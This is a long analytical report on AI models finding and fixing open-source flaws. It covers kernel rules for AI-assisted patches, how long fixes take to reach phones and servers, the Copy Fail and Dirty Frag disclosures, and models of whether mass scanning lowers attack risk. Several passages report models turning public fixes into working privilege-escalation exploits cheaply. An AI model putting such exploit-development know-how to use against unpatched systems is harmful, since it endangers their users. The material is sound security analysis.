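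The Linux kernel's documentation allows developers to use AI tools but makes a person responsible for the patch. A human, not an AI tool, must review the code and add the "Signed-off-by" line that every patch needs, which certifies the right to submit the code under the project's licence. An "Assisted-by" line should name the model and any special analysis tools.

These rules rely on trust, since a developer can leave out the label and a signature does not prove that the signer understood the patch. But maintainers know whom to ask when something breaks, and if they find that a model repeats a mistake, they can search for the patches it helped write.

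Kroah-Hartman's ban on most model-written patches in the staging area is stricter. Many newcomers learn kernel development by making small clean-ups in staging, so large numbers of automated clean-ups would have little value there.

Despite his objection, Kroah-Hartman told a conference that AI-written kernel patches had gone from obvious garbage to about two-thirds correct, according to AI Beat's news digest *The Bug Is Probably in This File*. The digest also reports that Sashiko, the kernel's AI reviewer, catches 53 per cent of bugs that had passed human review. Human approval therefore does not guarantee that a patch is correct either, although the 53 per cent figure is hard to judge without a count of Sashiko's false alarms.

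### Merging without a human reviewer

OpenAI calls automated patch generation "essential" because its models find flaws so quickly. A project could also merge such patches automatically, without human review. This would remove the slowest step in many projects and shorten the time in which attackers can use a known flaw. It would help most where nobody is available to review patches, as in a library whose only maintainer has left.

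Error rates are still too high for projects to merge AI-written patches on automatic checks alone. If a project merged every Opus 4.7 patch that stopped the crash and passed the existing tests, about three in ten would be faulty in some way, on Le and colleagues' figures, and maintainers could not identify the faulty ones from those checks. Because so many products copy shared code, one bad patch could break thousands of them or leave them open to attack.

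A wrong patch can also hide the flaw. Once a project announces a fix, users install it and stop worrying, while attackers can read the patch and look for what it missed. The 1Password researchers called unreviewed AI patches "a net-negative by a considerable margin". Le and colleagues say that a patch that silences the test but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all".

That goes too far for a flaw that attackers are already using. A crude check that blocks the known attack could protect many people for a few days, even if it rejects some legitimate files, as long as the maintainers keep the report open and say the fix is temporary.

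Automatic merging makes more sense for a company's own servers, where engineers can watch the effect of a patch and undo it within minutes. Library developers cannot take back a release that other companies have built into their products, so it is safer for them to use a second model that tries to break each patch before a maintainer reads it. A maintainer can also write down where the fix belongs before the model starts. This takes a few minutes and, in 1Password's test, made far more difference than anything else the researchers reported.

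## The delay between a published fix and protected machines

Even a correct patch protects nobody until it reaches the machines that run the code. In the meantime, anyone can read it.

### The route of a kernel fix

A kernel fix normally enters the mainline, Torvalds's source tree, first. The stable team then backports it to older versions, and a developer has to rework the patch if the surrounding code has changed. Distributions such as Debian and Red Hat take the result or do their own backport, then test it and publish a package. According to *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of whether models can reproduce known kernel flaws, this porting often takes dozens of days, and sometimes more than half a year because somebody overlooked the fix.

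After the owner installs a kernel update, the old kernel keeps running until the machine restarts. Operators who need to avoid a restart may use live patching, which changes the kernel while it runs. A cloud customer who rents a virtual machine has to update that machine's kernel, while the provider updates the host. A customer who rents only containers, which are packaged programs that share one kernel, usually has to wait for the provider to update it.

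Fixes take a longer route to phones. Google combines a long-term kernel with its own changes to make the Android Common Kernel, and creates dated release branches from it. A phone maker picks a branch, adds drivers and ships the result as firmware. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) followed the fixes for 17 kernel flaws that an ordinary Android app could exploit. Fixes that reached a vulnerable release branch took a median of 21.5 days to get there. The median rises to at least 71.4 days when branches that never got the fix are included.

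Fixes then took a median of 181 days to reach the firmware of Google's own Pixel 9 and Pixel 10, the longest wait of any stage. That median comes from only eight cases, but all took at least 60 days, and in nine other cases the fix still hadn't arrived when the study ended. Other phone makers start from the same branches and probably do no better.

Google was updating these phones throughout. A dated branch receives only selected fixes, so a phone can get new kernels regularly and still lack a particular fix. For one flaw, a branch with the fix was ready on 1 July 2026. By 15 September the Pixel 10 had received three firmware releases and two kernel updates, and it still had the flaw. Half of the eight fixes that did arrive came only when Google moved the phone to a newer branch.

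Browsers and managed office computers get fixes much sooner. The Anthropic study *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) measured the time between a Firefox fix appearing in the public source code and the release that contained it. For Windows, it used the timetable of Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers.

| Step | Typical delay |
|---|---|
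| Kernel fix to an Android release branch | 21.5 days where it arrived, at least 71.4 days overall |
| Kernel fix to Pixel firmware | 181 days where it arrived |
| Firefox fix to a Firefox release | 19 days |
| Windows update to 90 per cent of a company's computers | 7 days, with a forced restart on day 11 |

### FFmpeg inside other programs

On a Linux distribution, most programs that need FFmpeg share one installed copy of its libraries, so one package update fixes them all. FFmpeg's developers also publish small releases that fix older versions, which makes the distributions' work easier. By April, version 8.1 had fixed three of the flaws Claude Mythos Preview found, according to Carlini and colleagues, but distributions on older versions still needed the fixes backported.

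As with libcurl, many developers build FFmpeg into their own products, so a fix has to pass through many more steps to reach users. Slack and Discord, for example, use Electron, a toolkit that bundles Chromium so that developers can build desktop programs with web technology. An FFmpeg fix has to enter Chromium's copy of FFmpeg, then a new version of Electron, then a new version of Slack, and finally the user's computer. People also download a ready-made FFmpeg program for Windows, use it in a script that converts videos, and forget to update it.

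Researchers can time the Pixel's updates because Google publishes every firmware image. Doing the same for FFmpeg would be very hard because nobody has a full list of the programs that contain it.

How much the delay matters depends on where the videos come from. A website that converts strangers' uploads should install a fix within hours, and the companies that run such sites can do so because they often build FFmpeg themselves. A game that uses FFmpeg only to play its own videos can wait years without much danger.

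### From a published fix to a working exploit

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. If a kernel patch adds a missing length check to one function, attackers can find the flaw by reading perhaps five changed lines instead of the whole kernel, and the flaw remains in every unpatched copy.

Attackers can also find the flaw that an update fixes in closed software, by comparing the compiled program before and after the update. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on this task, notes that even critical systems stay unpatched for months to years. Microsoft publishes a Windows fix at the same time as the update that installs it, but an open-source project usually publishes the changed code before the release, so attackers can start work before users have an update to install.

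Working backwards from a patch to an exploit used to take scarce experts weeks. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 such exploits took a month or more. Users who updated within a few weeks were therefore fairly safe.

Three studies from 2026 suggest that they no longer are. Xiao and colleagues gave Anthropic's models, with safeguards off, recent fixes for Firefox and Windows. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a similar test on Firefox with the open-weight model GLM 5.3. Shehada and Qian used GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercially available model, and started from public kernel patches.

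| Target | Model | Working exploits | Time or model fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox's JavaScript engine, 18 fixes | Claude Mythos Preview | 8 | First in under an hour, all in about 12 hours |
| Firefox fixes awaiting release | GLM 5.3 | For 6 releases | About $1,000 each |
| Windows kernel, 21 fixes | Claude Mythos Preview | 8 | About $2,000 each |
| Android kernel, 152 candidate flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 | Median of 14.3 hours and $321 each |

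The $321 covers only the attempts that worked. Including the failures and the initial sorting, each Android exploit cost $1,692, which is still cheap for a way to take over a phone. Shehada and Qian call 17 a lower bound because most of the failed attempts ran out of budget.

These exploits are only part of an attack. The Firefox test in Anthropic's study ran the JavaScript engine on its own, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other defences. The Android and Windows exploits are local privilege escalations, so an attacker would first need a malicious app on the phone or an account on the computer. Finding victims and avoiding detection also take work. But writing the exploit was the step that needed the rarest skill, and the GLM result means attackers can do it with an open-weight model.

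Shehada and Qian also tested whether differences between kernel versions protect devices. They asked the model to adapt each of the 17 exploits to a newer kernel on the same branch and to one on a neighbouring branch. All 34 attempts succeeded, at a median cost of $11.59 on the same branch and $32.51 on the neighbouring one. On real phones, 12 of 14 attempts worked. Phones running slightly different kernels are therefore still open to practically the same attack, and systemic risk is higher than the variety of versions might suggest.

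An attacker may not even need the patch to find the flaw. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose agents found a flaw before the public patch was available, working from a rough idea of what it was about.

### Copy Fail, 23 March to 15 May

Theori's AI tool, Xint Code, found Copy Fail in about an hour of scanning the kernel's cryptography code. According to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag*, Theori reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, developers had proposed and reviewed patches by 25 March, and the fix entered the mainline on 1 April. The flaw received a CVE number on 22 April, and Theori published the details and a working exploit on 29 April.

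The fix had been public for four weeks, yet most users still could not install it. On 29 April, Gentoo developer James (2026) pointed out in *CVE-2026-31431*, a post to the public oss-security mailing list, that only kernel versions 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0 contained the fix. All older long-term branches were still vulnerable. Theori had demonstrated its exploit on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat and SUSE, all running kernels older than the fixed versions.

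Theori's page, Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, stated that "Most major distributions are shipping the fix now." That was premature, since InfoQ reports that the major distributions began shipping fixes in the days after the announcement. Older branches then got the fix too, and FOSS Force (2026) listed fixed versions back to 5.10.

Theori had given the kernel team a fully working exploit with its report. Brian Pak of Xint said the company learned only afterwards that such details do not automatically reach the distributions (James, 2026, *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*). A private mailing list, linux-distros, exists for that purpose. It accepts reports of kernel flaws once the kernel team has a fix and keeps them secret for at most 14 days. The kernel team does not forward reports to the list, so the finder has to.

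Some vulnerability finders have stopped giving Linux distributions advance notice. *CVE-2026-31431* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post by one of the people behind linux-distros, quotes the security firm Qualys, which found the distributions' testing useful but decided in March to deal only with the kernel team because its policies differ so much from those of linux-distros. For Copy Fail, a week's notice would have given distributions time to prepare packages, and Theori had four weeks in which to give it.

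Attackers quickly exploited Copy Fail, and UCLA noted reports of attacks by 30 April. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities under attack on 1 May. According to CyberInsider, federal civilian agencies had until 15 May to fix it. That deadline fell more than two weeks after a reliable exploit became public.

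### Dirty Frag, and the flaw its fix opened

The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had meanwhile found a similar pair of flaws in the kernel's networking code, together called Dirty Frag. Where a distribution's settings blocked one, an attacker could usually exploit the other. According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, Kim reported the flaws to the kernel's security team, and an embargo until 12 May was meant to allow time to prepare patches.

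A fix for the first flaw appeared in the public networking source tree on 5 May. Two days later, on 7 May, a researcher who uses the name SiCk published a working exploit. SiCk (2026) explained in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that the exploit came from reading the public fix, after another kernel expert had publicly remarked that the change resembled Copy Fail. SiCk had no contact with anyone under the embargo and apologised to Kim. The message does not mention an AI model.

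Kim also published on 7 May, at the request of the linux-distros maintainers, because an unrelated third party had broken the embargo. It is unclear whether that was SiCk. *Dirty Frag* (Link, 2026) quotes Kim's warning that "no patches exist for any distribution". AlmaLinux, a free distribution compatible with Red Hat's, released updates the next day. According to Microsoft (2026), the second flaw still had no fix on 8 May. The developers repaired it on about 10 May.

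SiCk's account suggests that the embargo would have been fragile even without a leak, because it covered discussion of the flaw but not the code that fixed it. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026), the Gentoo developer James thanked SiCk for correcting the record and added that this showed how people are "quickly going from fixes -> exploits".

The fix of 5 May also opened a new security hole. On 13 May researchers announced Fragnesia, another local privilege escalation in the same code, which William Bowling had found with an AI auditing tool, according to Help Net Security's *Fragnesia*. Solar Designer (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, passed on to the list Kim's analysis that the Dirty Frag repair had "accidentally activated" the flaw. Bowling's team described Fragnesia as a separate bug. Kim also found that the first proposed repair for Fragnesia closed one route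 but missed others.

Kroah-Hartman assigned a CVE number that day, in reply to a message noting that no stable kernel had the patch yet (Greg KH, 2026, *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*). Microsoft reported a patch on 14 May.

If Kim is right, the flaw was open for about nine days, and only on machines with the new fix. In this one respect, people who had updated quickly were worse off than people who had switched off the affected networking components. Kim advised keeping those components off until the analysis was complete, but that did not help companies whose virtual private networks depend on them.

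The confirmed damage was modest. Microsoft saw limited activity that might have involved Dirty Frag or Copy Fail, and could not tell which. In the case it described, an attacker who already had remote login access to a server gained full control of it. The attacker then changed a login file belonging to GLPI, a program for managing IT equipment, and read and deleted users' session data. As of 14 May, Microsoft had seen no attacks with Fragnesia. Attackers can erase their traces once they control a machine, so the true number of attacks is probably higher.

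### Picking the urgent fixes out of thousands

Kroah-Hartman responded to complaints about Copy Fail by saying that the kernel team had given it a CVE number and a severity score, which it rarely assigns. He suggested that customers who pay for a distribution should ask their supplier why it missed the signal.

The kernel team scored 168 CVEs on Saturday 25 April, with results from 7.1 to 9.8. Copy Fail got 7.8, and Solar Designer wrote, "By the score alone, this one really does not stand out." The explanation attached to the score covered forged data, broken encryption and crashes, but omitted that any user could take over the machine, even though the kernel team had for a month held an exploit that did this.

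There is a case for the kernel team's short public descriptions, since a label such as "easy root access" would help attackers find the flaw. But short descriptions hide flaws less well than they used to. Shehada and Qian estimate that a first screening of all the kernel changes from a 33-month period, more than 200,000, would cost about $15,000. A criminal group could afford that, and so could a distribution, though the distribution would then have to do a security team's work for every change.

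Other signals are weak as well:

- Google's monthly Android Security Bulletins had listed only three of the 17 flaws that Shehada and Qian exploited.
- Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and took full control through one.
- CISA's catalogue contains just over 20 Linux kernel flaws, according to Tenable, a company that sells vulnerability scanners. It is reliable, but a flaw enters it only after attacks have begun.

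Publicity seems to shorten the delay. The Pixel fixes for two widely discussed flaws reached firmware a median of 96 days after Google's kernel branches contained them, compared with 161 days for the rest. This compares three cases with five, so it is only a hint. Even for GhostLock, one of the widely discussed flaws, an article explaining how to exploit it on Android appeared 62 days before Google shipped fixed firmware.

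### Install everything, or start with the exposed machines

One answer is to install every stable update, as kernel developers have long advised, because nobody can tell in advance which bug fix will matter. Copy Fail supports this reasoning, since a distribution that picked fixes by severity score had little reason to hurry with the fix for it. Przymus and colleagues had already found that severity scores barely affect how long a kernel fix takes to arrive.

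However, the same episode shows that the advice works only on the newest branches. A company that had installed every release of the 6.12 long-term kernel was still vulnerable on 29 April, because no 6.12 release had the fix. The Pixel 10 was in a similar position in August. Updating everything quickly also introduces new bugs sooner, as happened with Fragnesia.

The alternative is to sort fixes by whether an attacker could reach the faulty code on a given machine. Shehada and Qian's pipeline is the best evidence that this can be done cheaply.

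| Filter | Kernel CVEs left |
|---|---|
| All those published from January 2024 to September 2026 | 10,301 |
| In code that an Android app might reach | 1,233 |
| Might corrupt memory or leak information | 612 |
| Present and reachable in a particular Android version | 152 |
| Triggered from an ordinary app | 38 |
| Turned into a working exploit | 17 |

The first filter removed 88 per cent of the entries using simple rules about file locations and permissions, without a model. The next two filters cost $1,164 in model fees. Like the triage of 481 CVEs in July, the exercise suggests that an operator can ignore most kernel flaws in an emergency.

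Sorting can also go wrong, leaving a dangerous flaw to wait as long as the harmless ones for a patch. Privacy Guides' *Two More Major Linux Vulnerabilities Discovered in the Same Class* (2026) reported that on 8 May the developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, said Android's standard access rules blocked Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and SiCk's variant. By November, Shehada and Qian's agent had exploited one of the two Dirty Frag flaws from an ordinary app on a Pixel 10 with standard firmware. Presumably the rules stopped the exploits that were public in May, and the agent found another route. A judgement that nobody can reach a flaw is therefore reliable only if the search for a route was thorough.

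Deciding which machines to patch first is safer than deciding which flaws to patch. On its Copy Fail page, Theori ranked shared hosts and servers that run strangers' code, such as those that automatically test proposed changes to a project, ahead of ordinary servers and laptops. That ranking holds for almost any local privilege escalation, and an operator can set it before the next one appears. A sensible policy is to patch the exposed machines within hours or days and give the rest every stable update on a routine schedule. When no fix exists, switching off the faulty component can protect the exposed machines, but it does not always work. Theori's workaround failed on some common business kernels because they had the component built in, and it did not protect against Dirty Frag.

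Phone owners cannot choose between these policies because only Google or another manufacturer can decide which fixes go into the firmware. The manufacturer could run a pipeline like Shehada and Qian's on every upstream change.

### Pressure on vendors

Official and commercial advice now favours speed. In May Anthropic urged software developers to shorten their patch cycles and press users harder to update, and companies to spend less time testing patches before installing them. It also recommended measures that help even when a patch is late, such as stricter default settings and two-factor authentication. Mozilla now releases small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, which shortens the time between a fix becoming public and users being able to install it.

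Anthropic's advice is voluntary, and CISA's deadlines bind only US federal civilian agencies. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies more widely, to manufacturers of nearly all software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under its timetable, the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attacks on a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and deliver a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. It must also tell affected users. These duties cover products already on the market, but volunteers who do not sell their software are largely exempt.

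If those rules had applied in April, commercial Linux suppliers would have had to report Copy Fail within a day of learning that attackers were using it against their products. But a report does not patch any machines, and a phone maker that leaves a public fix out of its firmware for six months has nothing to report unless it learns that attackers are using the flaw.

The Act's wider duties start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to repair vulnerabilities "without delay" and, where feasible, send out security updates separately from new features. They must also keep a list of at least the main components in each product, which should make it easier to find old copies of FFmpeg. The Act sets no deadline in days for repairs, so regulators and courts will have to decide whether 181 days is too long.

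## Whether finding and fixing more flaws lowers the risk of attack

A published fix protects the machines that install it, but it also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can exploit it on machines that don't. When a phone waits six months for a kernel fix, finding and repairing the flaw could do more harm than leaving it alone. Security researchers were debating this long before AI companies began scanning open-source code.

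### Rescorla's case against looking

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security researcher Eric Rescorla compared several ways the discovery of a flaw could play out. In one, an honest researcher finds the flaw and tells the vendor, who publishes a fix. Attacks begin that day and fade as owners patch or attackers lose interest. In another, an attacker finds the flaw and uses it quietly with a few associates until somebody notices. The vendor then publishes a fix, and the same public wave of attacks follows.

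Honest discovery saves the cost of the private attacks, C_priv, but not the cost of the public wave, C_pub. There is also a third possibility: nobody else ever finds the flaw, and silence costs nothing. If p is the chance that an attacker finds it later, reporting the flaw lowers the expected cost of attacks only when

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If private attacks do a tenth as much damage as the public wave, reporting is worthwhile only when p exceeds 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent.

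Rescorla estimated p, the chance that a flaw will be rediscovered, by checking whether the supply of flaws runs out. If a program has few flaws and researchers keep removing them, discoveries should slow down, and any remaining flaw has a good chance of being rediscovered. If discoveries never slow down, the supply is practically endless and p is close to zero.

Rescorla used ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, to count the flaws reported in each quarter after the release of Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. He found no statistically significant decline for any of them. Grouping flaws by the year in which they first appeared showed a clear decline only for 1999. Pooling all the data produced a decline with a half-life of about two and a half years, but this exaggerates the effect because a program released late in the study cannot yet have any old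 flaws.

Even on the pooled figures, reporting a flaw brings forward harm that might otherwise come years later, and economists usually discount later losses. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, attacks that start in secret would have to cost 12 per cent more than attacks that follow the release of a fix for reporting to be worthwhile. At 12 per cent a year, they would have to cost 52 per cent more. Rescorla doubted that the extra cost reached even 10 per cent, because secret attacks tend to be discovered within about a month.

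Rescorla's data showed no clear benefit from finding flaws, but did not rule one out. Rescorla recommended moving some effort from finding flaws to patching faster and recovering from attacks, with an exception for research into automatic ways of finding flaws. That exception might cover the early experiments with AI models, but hardly a service that routinely scans hundreds of projects.

Rescorla assumed that all flaws were equally likely to be found next, so two researchers would rarely find the same one. Thor Lancelot Simon quickly objected on a mailing list that experience suggested otherwise. Rescorla (2004) replied that independent rediscovery was "certainly an open question". Kernel maintainers now receive duplicate reports within days of each other, which suggests that Simon was right, at least for heavily searched code.

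### The reply from OpenBSD

Two years later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter criticized the ICAT data, which often omitted older versions that contained a flaw and so made old flaws look new. They instead dated each flaw by hand from OpenBSD's source history, covering the seven and a half years from version 2.3 in May 1998.

People reported 140 vulnerabilities in that time, 87 of which were already in version 2.3. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. In the best-fitting statistical model, the rate fell from about one report every 20 days to one every 42 days. The model implied that people had found 67.6 per cent of the old flaws, which would leave about 42 in the code.

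Ozment and Schechter's study is better evidence than Rescorla's about how the rate of reports changed, but it covers only OpenBSD, an unusual project they picked because its developers care so much about security. If reports had not slowed down there, they probably would not have slowed down anywhere, but a decline in OpenBSD does not imply one in FFmpeg.

They also could not measure how hard people were searching, and reports can fall because flaws are scarce or because fewer people are looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla's software and the Tomcat web server, the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) studied the extreme case of OpenSSL after the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, which exposed the memory of many secure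 web servers. Development activity tripled, and by the end of 2016 people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. OpenSSL had few known flaws before Heartbleed because few people had looked for them.

The decline in OpenBSD's vulnerability seems to have lasted. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues found that OpenBSD became less vulnerable between 1998 and 2020, as did Firefox between 2011 and 2020. They add that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code.

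The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's work had uncovered a 23-year-old use-after-free in the part of OpenBSD's kernel that lets programs coordinate with one another. That flaw and the 1998 one that Claude Mythos Preview found were both in the code when Ozment and Schechter did their count, but nobody had reported either. Their estimate of the remaining flaws therefore covered only those that people using the methods of 2005 would eventually find.

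### A condition for one flaw

Rescorla's inequality leaves out the chance that attackers find a flaw while the report is waiting in somebody's queue. Including it takes four quantities:

- q is the chance that attackers find the flaw unaided if no programme looks for it.
- s is the chance that they find it before the programme's fix comes out.
- e is the chance that somebody turns the published fix into an exploit.
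- u is the share of machines that still lack the fix at that point.

Suppose that a zero-day reaches every machine and that a successful attack costs the same whether it uses a zero-day or an n-day. Finding and fixing the flaw then lowers the expected loss when

q > s + e × u.

The left side is the expected share of machines lost without the programme, and the right side is the share lost with it. The sum slightly overstates the harm because it double-counts some flaws that attackers already had before the fix.

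An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on patching. Suppose q is 0.10, s is 0.02 and e is 0.3. If 20 per cent of machines are unpatched when the exploit appears, the right side is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08, which is less than q, so the programme helps. If 40 per cent are unpatched, it is 0.14, which is more than q, so the programme does harm. The break-even point is u = (q − s)/e, or about 27 per cent.

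The same fix can therefore help one group of users and hurt another. Mozilla can get a Firefox fix to most users within weeks, so u falls quickly. For the Pixel phones that Shehada and Qian studied, exploits took hours and fixes took months, so u was practically 1. They produced 17 exploits from 152 candidate flaws, so e was at least 0.11. A programme helps those phones only if attackers would otherwise have found more than about one in nine of the flaws it fixes.

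The assumption that zero-day and n-day attacks cause equal losses is convenient but unrealistic. Attackers who hold a zero-day often use it on a few valuable targets, because wide use would expose it, whereas criminals use n-days on anyone who has not patched. This supports Rescorla's argument. If a zero-day attack did half the damage that the formula assumes, q and s would both halve, and the example with 20 per cent of machines unpatched would change from a gain to a loss (0.05 against 0.07).

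The case for scanning is stronger for people who worry mainly about systemic disasters than for people who add up ordinary break-ins. A thousand hospitals losing their computers in the same week is worse than a thousand losing them over three years, because they would all need the same few specialists at once. If harm grows with the square of the share of machines hit, scanning is again a gain in the example with 40 per cent unpatched, because the right side becomes 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.4² = 0.068.

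### What AI does for attackers

Attackers' use of AI probably raises every term, and the clearest evidence concerns e. In April 2026 Anthropic described a test on flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, all of which Mozilla had fixed in version 148. Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, and in another 29 attempts it got as far as controlling the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on.

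Attackers also have cheaper ways to search for new flaws, which raises q. TechSpot (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects. The people who found them were reporting them, but attackers can run the same open-weight model. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, an article on the October kernel run, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI tools had almost certainly increased the discovery of zero-days.

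The same searches raise s, since a flaw that waits months for review gives attackers more time to find it. They also raise u, even though they don't change how quickly anyone patches, because more machines are still unpatched when an exploit arrives after a day instead of a month.

These changes do not all favour the same side, as another set of invented numbers shows.

| Situation | q | s | e | Programme helps if fewer machines than this are unpatched |
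|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 27% |
| Attackers use AI only to write exploits from fixes | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Attackers also use AI to find flaws | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 33% |
| The same, but fixes take much longer | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 11% |

The worst time for mass scanning is when models are good at turning fixes into exploits but attackers rarely use them to find new flaws. Attackers then get most of their targets from the scanning programmes' fixes. Once attackers also search heavily for new flaws, scanning becomes worthwhile again if the fixes come out quickly. The maintainers' backlog therefore weakens the case for scanning as well as delaying its benefits.

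OpenAI predicts that within a few years, if a project has vulnerabilities, "frontier models will likely be able to discover them" (quoted in Help Net Security). If so, q would approach 1 for code that attackers care about, and fixing a flaw would almost always be better than leaving it. This is the best argument for scanning now. OpenAI sells the scanning, but its kernel results make the prediction plausible. The argument is less persuasive for small libraries, because attackers who could search them may never bother.

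### Whether the stock of flaws is shrinking

The condition treats each flaw separately, but an attacker who wants control of a Linux server needs only one. Suppose that attackers have a 1 per cent chance of finding any particular kernel flaw, independently of the others. If there are N flaws, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − 0.99^N.

With 948 flaws, the chance is over 99.9 per cent. Fixing half of them lowers it to 99.1 per cent. With 100 flaws left it is 63 per cent, and with 20 left it is 18 per cent, so most of the reduction comes from fixing the last 100 flaws. This is only a sketch, since real flaws are not equally easy to find, but it explains why the number of remaining flaws matters so much. Rescorla noted a similar argument by Ross Anderson, that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours the attacker.

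OpenAI's kernel searches are the best recent evidence about that stock. TechRadar puts the June total, from GPT-5.5-Cyber, at 24 local privilege escalations. ENTER.CO reports that GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 in July for $513,690. A newer model produced 948 in October. Root.cz's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* stresses that this was roughly five times the July result, even though developers had been patching the kernel throughout.

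A pessimistic reading is that the stock of flaws is so large that three months of fixes made no visible difference. July's list was clearly far from complete. If the kernel still had 948 flaws that an ordinary user could exploit, fixing 166 of them would have done little to hinder an attacker with October's model.

On an optimistic reading, the October run found more flaws because the model was better, not because the kernel had become worse. OpenAI also spent 2.4 times as much, and each dollar bought 2.4 times as many flaws, which together account for the increase. The flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol could find may have become much scarcer between July and October, while October's model found others that Sol had missed. New code probably explains little of the increase, because people find only about 5 per cent of kernel vulnerabilities within 90 days of their introduction, based on the lifetimes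 that Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated.

Both readings fit the published numbers because OpenAI changed the model and the budget at the same time as the kernel changed. To tell which is right, OpenAI could run GPT-5.6 Sol again on the same parts of the latest kernel, with July's budget and instructions. If it found 40 flaws instead of 166, the fixes would have removed most of what a model of that strength can find, whereas a count of 160 would mean they had removed almost none of it. OpenAI would also need to rerun the model on the old kernel, because two runs on identical code do not produce identical lists.

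Those two runs on the old kernel would also give a rough estimate of the total. Ecologists count fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it and checking how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If two runs found n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in both lists, the estimate is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If two runs each found 166 flaws, the estimated total would be about 230 with 120 flaws in common, and nearly 700 with only 40 in common. The true number would be higher, because the method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, while the easy ones tend to turn up in both runs. The estimate also covers only flaws that the model used can find, so a stronger model could make it useless a few months later, as happened to the estimate for OpenBSD.

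Even a strong model can miss flaws in code it has examined. Notebookcheck's *Bad Epoll* describes a kernel flaw that gives any local user full control of a Linux desktop, a server or an Android device. Mythos had reviewed that section of the code and found a related flaw but missed this one, which the researcher Jaeyoung Chung found. One miss is not enough to estimate how often models miss flaws, but it is a reason not to treat a scanned file as clean.

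Publishing a flaw also draws attention to similar ones nearby, as Techzine reports happened after Copy Fail. This helps when honest researchers find them first, but one fix can also raise q for several unfixed flaws.

### Attacks on flaws that Anthropic found

In an audit for VulnCheck, Garrity compared the 442 CVEs traced to Anthropic with VulnCheck's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Only two (0.45 per cent) were on the list, CVE-2026-61500 and CVE-2026-26980. Garrity took this as a sign that the danger Anthropic described in April was not materialising.

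The figure fits two explanations because it does not measure q, the number of flaws attackers would have found without Anthropic. A critic can argue that attackers never wanted these flaws, so fixing them prevented very little, while a defender of the programme can argue that the fixes came before attackers had time to use them.

If publishing fixes regularly led to attacks, more than two of the 442 flaws should have appeared on VulnCheck's list by November. The combined harm from early discovery and attacks on unpatched machines looks small so far, so the programme would do more good than harm even if attackers would have found only a few per cent of these flaws by themselves. I read the number as mildly favourable to Anthropic.

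The evidence is limited, though. With only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.05 and 1.6 per cent. Many of the fixes are recent, and victims often discover attacks late or never. The list also cannot include the thousands of reported flaws that still have no fix or CVE.

A low rate is also normal. Sultan Alsawaf triaged July's 481 kernel CVEs, which came from many finders, and judged none worth an emergency patch. The useful comparison would be with flaws of similar severity, in similar software, that people found without AI. Anthropic's 442 make up only about 0.5 per cent of the 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by early November, so even if none of them were ever exploited, overall attack figures would hardly change.

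Those overall figures got worse during the year. Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August, according to ENTER.CO. The group warned that the number of vulnerabilities under attack had followed a similar path, ITPro reports. If both roughly doubled, a newly disclosed flaw was about as likely to be attacked as before, but defenders had about twice as many attacked flaws to deal with.

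The rise in the number of flaws under attack is evidence against the idea that AI has only added harmless bugs to the catalogue. It does not show that scanning caused the attacks, because attackers got better models in the same months and security companies may have become better at noticing attacks. The counts also cover all kinds of software, most of it outside the open-source programmes.

### Firefox and the Pwn2Own contest

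Firefox offers the most encouraging evidence. Mozilla has fixed hundreds of flaws found by AI, and OpenAI said in June that its models had found and patched critical vulnerabilities in major browsers. One was in Firefox's support for WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code inside web pages. Mozilla patched it two days before the 2026 Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, where entrants attack fully updated software. Five of the six entries against Firefox were then withdrawn.

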